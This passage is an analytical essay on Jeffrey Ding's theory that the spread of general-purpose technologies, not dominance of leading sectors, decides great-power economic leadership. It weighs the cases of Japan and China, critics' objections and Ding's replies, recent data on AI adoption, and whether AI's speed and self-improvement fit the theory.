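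Evidence on how widely growth spread across industries supports Ding more. The economist Peter Temin reasoned that if Britain had advanced only in cotton and iron, it would have begun importing other manufactured goods. He found that it kept exporting many of them, which suggests that its productivity was improving across much of manufacturing.

Japan did what a country should do according to leading-sector theory. In the late 1980s its companies made about three-quarters of the world's DRAM chips, the main type of computer memory, and were also strong in consumer electronics. In an interview with EIG (2024), an American think tank, Ding says that Japan started at around 30 per cent of the American productivity level and at one point came within 5 per cent of it. The catch-up stalled in the 1990s.

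Ding attributes this to slow diffusion. American firms adopted computers across a wider range of industries, and American universities trained more people who could put them to use. US productivity growth rose from about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to over 2.5 per cent in the following decade. Much of the gain came in wholesaling, retailing and finance, which buy computers but do not make them.

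This is good evidence that dominating new industries is not enough. It is weaker evidence that diffusion made the difference, because Japan's property and stock market bubble burst at the start of the 1990s and left its banks with years of bad loans. That would have held back growth even if Japan had had plenty of software engineers.

### Was Japan too small?

David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he argues that the total size of an economy is what matters, and that Japan had too few people. He put the two populations in the 1990s at 130 million and 350 million, so Japan would have needed roughly three times America's output per head to match its economy. His American figure is about 100 million too high for 1990, but Japan had only about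 half of America's population and would still have needed about twice America's output per head.

Ding replied that he was interested in productivity among states that are both large and efficient, and that Japan ranked among the top six on a measure combining the two. He said that in the first half of the 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total GDP reached 71 per cent.

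The figures of 71 per cent for Japan's total output and 85 per cent for its output per head, both relative to America's, cannot be on the same price basis. Japan had half America's population, so 85 per cent of the output per head would have given it an economy a little over 40 per cent as large. The 71 per cent figure matches conversion at market exchange rates in the mid-1990s, when the yen was unusually strong, while the 85 per cent figure adjusts for Japan's high prices. With that adjustment, Japan's total output was never close to America's.

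Kang is therefore right that Japan was a poor candidate to become the world's largest economy. But Ding's theory is meant to explain productivity, and population does not explain why Japan's productivity rose so quickly for decades and then stalled. The objection is a bigger problem for Ding's use of Japan to test leading-sector theory. A supporter of that theory could say that Japan made all the gains the theory predicts but was too small for them to make it the leading power.

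Kang also blamed Japan's unwillingness to reform. Its economy grew by only 0.97 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, which he found more telling than any difference in diffusion. Ding's reply dealt with population and did not address this argument.

### Which technologies count

The results depend heavily on which technologies Ding treats as general-purpose. He leaves out railways and cars, although the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar include both in their well-known list of general-purpose technologies. One defence is that railways and cars provide a single service, transport, whereas electricity became part of thousands of products and processes. Railways would be hard for Ding to explain, because Britain pioneered them, built a dense network and still lost its lead.

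Ding also had several candidate technologies to choose from in each period. For the first industrial revolution, they were iron, the steam engine and the factory system. Steam is the most famous, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that it contributed very little to British productivity growth before 1830, and Ding gives the main role to iron. For the second, he gives it to machine tools rather than electricity, which came too late. Rejecting a candidate whose timing does not fit is legitimate, but a researcher who can choose among several is more likely to find one that fits by chance. Reviewers such as Drezner also doubt that anyone can identify the right technology in advance.

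The two theories overlap as well, since Ding lists iron and steam as both leading sectors and general-purpose technologies. He can separate the theories only by tracing how each technology affected the economy, which requires judgements about dates and industries that historians still dispute. A country can also be strong at both inventing and adopting, as the United States was with computers.

Three cases can show that a mechanism is plausible and that its rival fails in some important instances, but not how often diffusion decides the outcome. Nor can they separate the contribution of skill infrastructure from that of ample finance, natural resources and a large home market, all of which America had in 1900. Ding added a statistical comparison of more countries for the book.

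### From economic to military power

The dissertation stops at economic leadership and leaves military power largely to other scholars. Ding explored part of that subject with Allan Dafoe, who directed the Oxford centre where Ding had worked. In "The Logic of Strategic Assets" (2021), summarised on Ding's *Research* page, they argue that a state should call a technology strategic only if it has important effects on rivalry between states that firms or armed forces will not take into account on their own. For example, a country may depend on a foreign supplier, though no single company has enough reason to pay for an alternative. In "Engines of Power" (2023), they apply the idea of general-purpose technologies to war. They expect the military effects of these technologies to be broad and delayed, and to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Their main example is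 again electricity. According to the paper's *Supplementary Appendix*, HMS Inflexible became the first warship with electric lighting in 1881, but by the First World War only a third of Britain's dreadnought battleships had electric control of all their guns.

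## From dissertation to book: China, the critics and the evidence since

Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), closely follows the plan of his dissertation. Both have eight chapters, including one on each of the three industrial revolutions and one on AI and the rivalry between the United States and China. For the book, he dropped the separate chapter on how he set up his case studies and added a statistical chapter on software engineering skills and computerisation.

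For the new chapter, Ding compared skill infrastructure in software engineering with the spread of computers across a larger group of countries. The sample mixed developed and emerging economies and covered 1995 to 2020, according to *Jeffrey Ding. Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review by Gao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University. The results supported the theory's prediction that countries with a wider base of software engineers will computerise faster.

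This tests one link in the argument, from skills to adoption. The evidence for the link from adoption to a productivity lead still comes from the historical cases. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because firms that buy computers create demand for software courses. Ding told The Wire China that rich countries tend to adopt new technology faster. Rich countries can also afford more universities, so wealth may contribute to both skills and adoption.

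### China's diffusion deficit

Ding had applied the theory to China before the book came out, in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), first published online in 2023. He argued that people who called China a science and technology superpower were looking at its capacity to innovate and neglecting its capacity to adopt. He sorted indicators from global indexes into measures of innovation, such as the research reputation of a country's top three universities and the research budgets of its top three firms, and measures of diffusion, such as links between universities and industry. China's average rank was around the top 10 for innovation and closer to the 40s for diffusion.

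The choice of indicators probably widens this gap. A country of 1.4 billion people has a good chance of producing three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets, but its size doesn't improve the links between an ordinary university and local firms. China also ranks only about seventieth in income per head, so although its place in the 40s puts it behind the United States in diffusion, it probably doesn't lag other countries with similar incomes.

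Ding used two historical cases to show why adoption deserves more weight. In the late nineteenth century, the United States was well behind the scientific frontier but still became the leading economy. The Soviet Union after the Second World War, by contrast, trained many scientists and launched the first satellite, but its factories were slow to adopt new methods. For instance, Soviet engineers helped pioneer continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, but by the 1980s Japanese steelmakers used it for most of their output and Soviet ones for only a small part. The parallel with China is loose, since Soviet factories faced almost no competition and Chinese manufacturers face a great deal.

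China was far behind the United States in adopting computers, cloud computing and industrial software, all of which firms need before they can make much use of AI. An essay in China Leadership Monitor describes the result as an "AI implementation gap" and attributes part of it to regulation. Many people cite high-speed rail and mobile payments as evidence that China is better than the United States at putting technology to use, but Ding told The Wire China that these are special cases. The government can order a railway and absorb the cost, and a payment app is cheap and spreads easily where few people have credit cards. A factory owner has to expect a profit before paying for cloud computing or industrial software, and firms in China's poorer inland provinces have less to spend.

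Ding also thinks that Chinese leaders have "learned the wrong lessons" from past industrial revolutions. They have been better at meeting their targets for research spending, which produces inventions, than at meeting their targets for education spending, which produces people who can apply them. He approves of the freedom Beijing has given local governments in technology policy, because people close to a fast-changing technology can adjust sooner. He said an AI policy written three years earlier might have centred on computer vision and missed large language models. He worried that the central government was taking some of that freedom back.

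### Counting the engineers

In February 2023 Ding testified before the Commission again, this time on human capital. Ding (2023) repeated that China was far from a science and technology superpower, but acknowledged that innovation might matter more than diffusion for prestige, control of supply chains and military power. In September he gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a similar caveat, that his evidence was mainly about economic competition.

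Ding measures AI skills by counting the universities with at least one researcher who has published at an established AI conference. The United States had 159 and China had 29. He chose this low threshold to see how far competence extended beyond famous institutions such as Tsinghua and Peking University. In the book he concludes that the United States was, for the time being, better placed to build the skill infrastructure for AI.

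The measure fits Ding's theory less well than he suggests. His own example of a valuable worker is Yuan Wenkai, who manages automation at a warehouse company controlled by Alibaba and graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong. A vocational school is unlikely to employ anyone who publishes at AI conferences, so Ding's count would leave out schools like Yuan's. Gao points to a Chinese certificate programme that trained over 4 million technicians in AI-related skills between 2019 and 2023. He regards it as support for Ding's framework, but it is also evidence against Ding's ranking of the two countries. Comparing the 4 million certificates with the 130 additional universities requires knowing what the certificate holders can do.

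### Critics and replies

*Asia Policy*, a journal of the National Bureau of Asian Research, published four reviews of the book in October 2025, along with a response from Ding. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, found the history persuasive but the theory of little use for the future. He objected that nobody can say in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that a country might need quite different institutions if green technology ended up in wider use than AI.

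Ding replied that forecasts can be useful without being perfect. He cited the economist Sergio Petralia, who counts the technical fields covered by patents that use a technology's vocabulary. Ding had told The Wire China that AI does better than biotechnology or blockchain on similar tests based on patent citations and job advertisements. Such measures partly answer the objection because they let researchers compare candidate technologies before the productivity gains arrive. But patents record what inventors expect to be useful, and a technology can appear in many fields without raising output much in any of them.

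Drezner's second objection is that if the gains take decades, the politicians who pay for them will have left office before they appear. Ding offered the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as a counterexample because it includes long-term programmes to train scientists and engineers. The example is awkward because most of the money Congress appropriated in the act was for chip factories, as a leading-sector theorist would recommend. Ding's stronger answer is that governments can also use a theory to decide what to avoid. He thinks Washington should avoid shutting out Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. Following that advice would cost little, and the case for it doesn't depend on exactly how long the gains take.

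Ding was less patient with the idea that he owed politicians an easier answer. He quoted a line from the television series *Mad Men*, "That's what the money is for!", and said that his job was to explain how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers and that it was up to politicians to act on the explanation.

Drezner also complained that the book has no politics in it. Diffusion creates winners and losers, and some of the losers will resist it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, made a related point about political "firewalls", such as the Trump administration's efforts to block renewable energy. Ding accepted that he had not explained why some countries build better skill infrastructure than others, but suggested that decentralised systems might respond faster to demand for new skills. He also noted that the benefits of diffusion are spread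 thinly over many firms, while a policy for one favoured industry has a small group of obvious winners. That would help explain why governments keep choosing policies that favour one industry, but he has yet to test this hypothesis.

David Kang, who had raised an objection about Japan's size, also argued that China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per head to match the size of its economy. Ding replied that China's GDP was about 65 per cent of America's, which left it further behind than Japan had been at its peak, and that its productivity gap was also wider. He is right about GDP at market exchange rates. Adjusted for prices, however, China's economy has been larger than America's for about a decade, so productivity is the better support for his claim.

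Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asked who decides what counts as successful adoption. He warned that governments tend to overstate how well their systems work, and that a technology can be widespread but badly maintained. Ding agreed that the question was worth asking but left it open, because Petralia's method measures a technology's breadth and not its use. He also did not address one of Wei and Solingen's questions, whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers. He ended his response by writing that after some seven years his thinking might have "calcified too much", and that he hoped others would continue the work.

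### Adoption since the book

In December 2024 Ding told EIG that China was still "very much a fast follower" in AI. In the 2025 roundtable he wrote that the United States was well positioned to win the race to diffuse AI. Figures on AI use in the two countries only partly support that view.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI, mid-2025 | 54.6% of those aged 18–64 | 36.5% of the whole population |
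| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | 65% | 83% |
| Organisations that had fully implemented it, 2024 | 24% | 19% |

The American figure for people comes from a national survey of 18- to 64-year-olds by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Chinese one comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, and is a share of the whole population. China's 36.5 per cent was 515 million people, about twice as many as six months earlier. Roughly 900 million Chinese are between 18 and 64. If four-fifths of the users were in that age group, its rate would have been about 46 per cent, much closer to the American one.

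The figures for organisations come from a survey of 1,600 managers worldwide by the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes. A larger share of the Chinese respondents had started using generative AI, but a larger share of the Americans had fully implemented it. That is roughly what Ding would expect, though a five-point gap in a survey of this size is weak evidence. Managers who answer a software company's survey probably also work for larger and more technical organisations than most.

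The US Census Bureau surveys a much wider range of businesses and gets much lower figures. It found that 3.7 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 9 per cent in mid-2025. Late in 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure rose to about 17 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. China publishes no equivalent series, so the comparison that matters most for Ding's theory, between ordinary firms in the two countries, is still missing.

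China's policy has moved towards Ding's recommendations. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The 2017 plan set targets for the AI industry's output, but the new guidelines set targets for use, with intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. This is hard to describe as leading-sector thinking, so Ding's judgement that Chinese leaders learned the wrong lessons needs updating.

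Such a target is much easier to set than to meet in a useful way. A company can install an AI assistant to satisfy an official and then ignore it, and a new phone might count as an intelligent device whatever its owner does with it. On Ding's account, mandates work best where the state can bear the cost, which is not the case for a factory's software. But open-weight models remove one of the obstacles he described, because a firm can run them without paying for a licence. The host of Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* asked Ding whether China's enthusiasm for open source might at last be closing the deficit. Open source could make adoption much cheaper, but a firm would still need computers, orderly data and people who know how to use them.

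None of this can confirm or refute Ding's main forecast, because he expects the economic contest over AI to take decades and would not expect a decisive productivity gap within two years of the book.

### Whether AI fits the theory

Of the theory's claims, the long delay seems the least likely to hold for AI. Bick and his colleagues found that use of generative AI was spreading faster than use of the personal computer or the internet had. Three years after ChatGPT came out, more than half of working-age Americans had used it or a similar tool, compared with about 20 per cent for the personal computer three years after IBM launched its model and about 30 per cent for the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. People already owned the phones and laptops they needed, whereas adopting the dynamo or the computer had required new equipment.

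The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to this kind of evidence in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, pointing out that a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. In an earlier round of the same survey, about 40 per cent of adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. They expect organisations to change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Ding makes the same argument about electricity in factories. Hours of use have grown since that survey, but trying a technology is still different from reorganising work around it.

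A different challenge to Ding's theory is that AI systems can do a growing share of the work of the engineers at its centre. A manager who can describe a problem in plain language may get working software without hiring a programmer. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. If AI caused the fall, a large supply of average programmers may be worth less than Ding assumed, though higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring could explain some of it.

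Firms may still need many people who understand both AI and their own business, such as Yuan in his warehouse. Ding could also say that skill infrastructure is changing form, as it has before. But if AI agents count as part of that infrastructure, a country could make up for a shortage of engineers by buying computing power. The contest would then depend much more on chips and electricity than on schools. The United States might still win, but for a different reason than the book gives.

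The most serious challenge is to the assumption that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead could become a durable one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought that March, stated the condition under which software progress would speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the quality of AI software r times. If AI does the research, better software also means faster research, and

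growth rate of cumulative research ∝ (cumulative research)^(r − 1)

Growth keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. So if two countries are on the same path and one is six months behind, the ratio between their capabilities grows when r is above 1, stays constant when r equals 1 and shrinks when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson thought a value above 1 was plausible.

Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a shortage could hold progress back even if r is high. A rival could also gain ground by stealing the leader's model or training its own on that model's answers. And if a laboratory keeps its best system to itself, the system can't raise productivity in factories, shops or hospitals. Ding's question about adoption would therefore apply again as soon as the leader tried to turn its advantage into economic growth, though a military advantage might come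 sooner.
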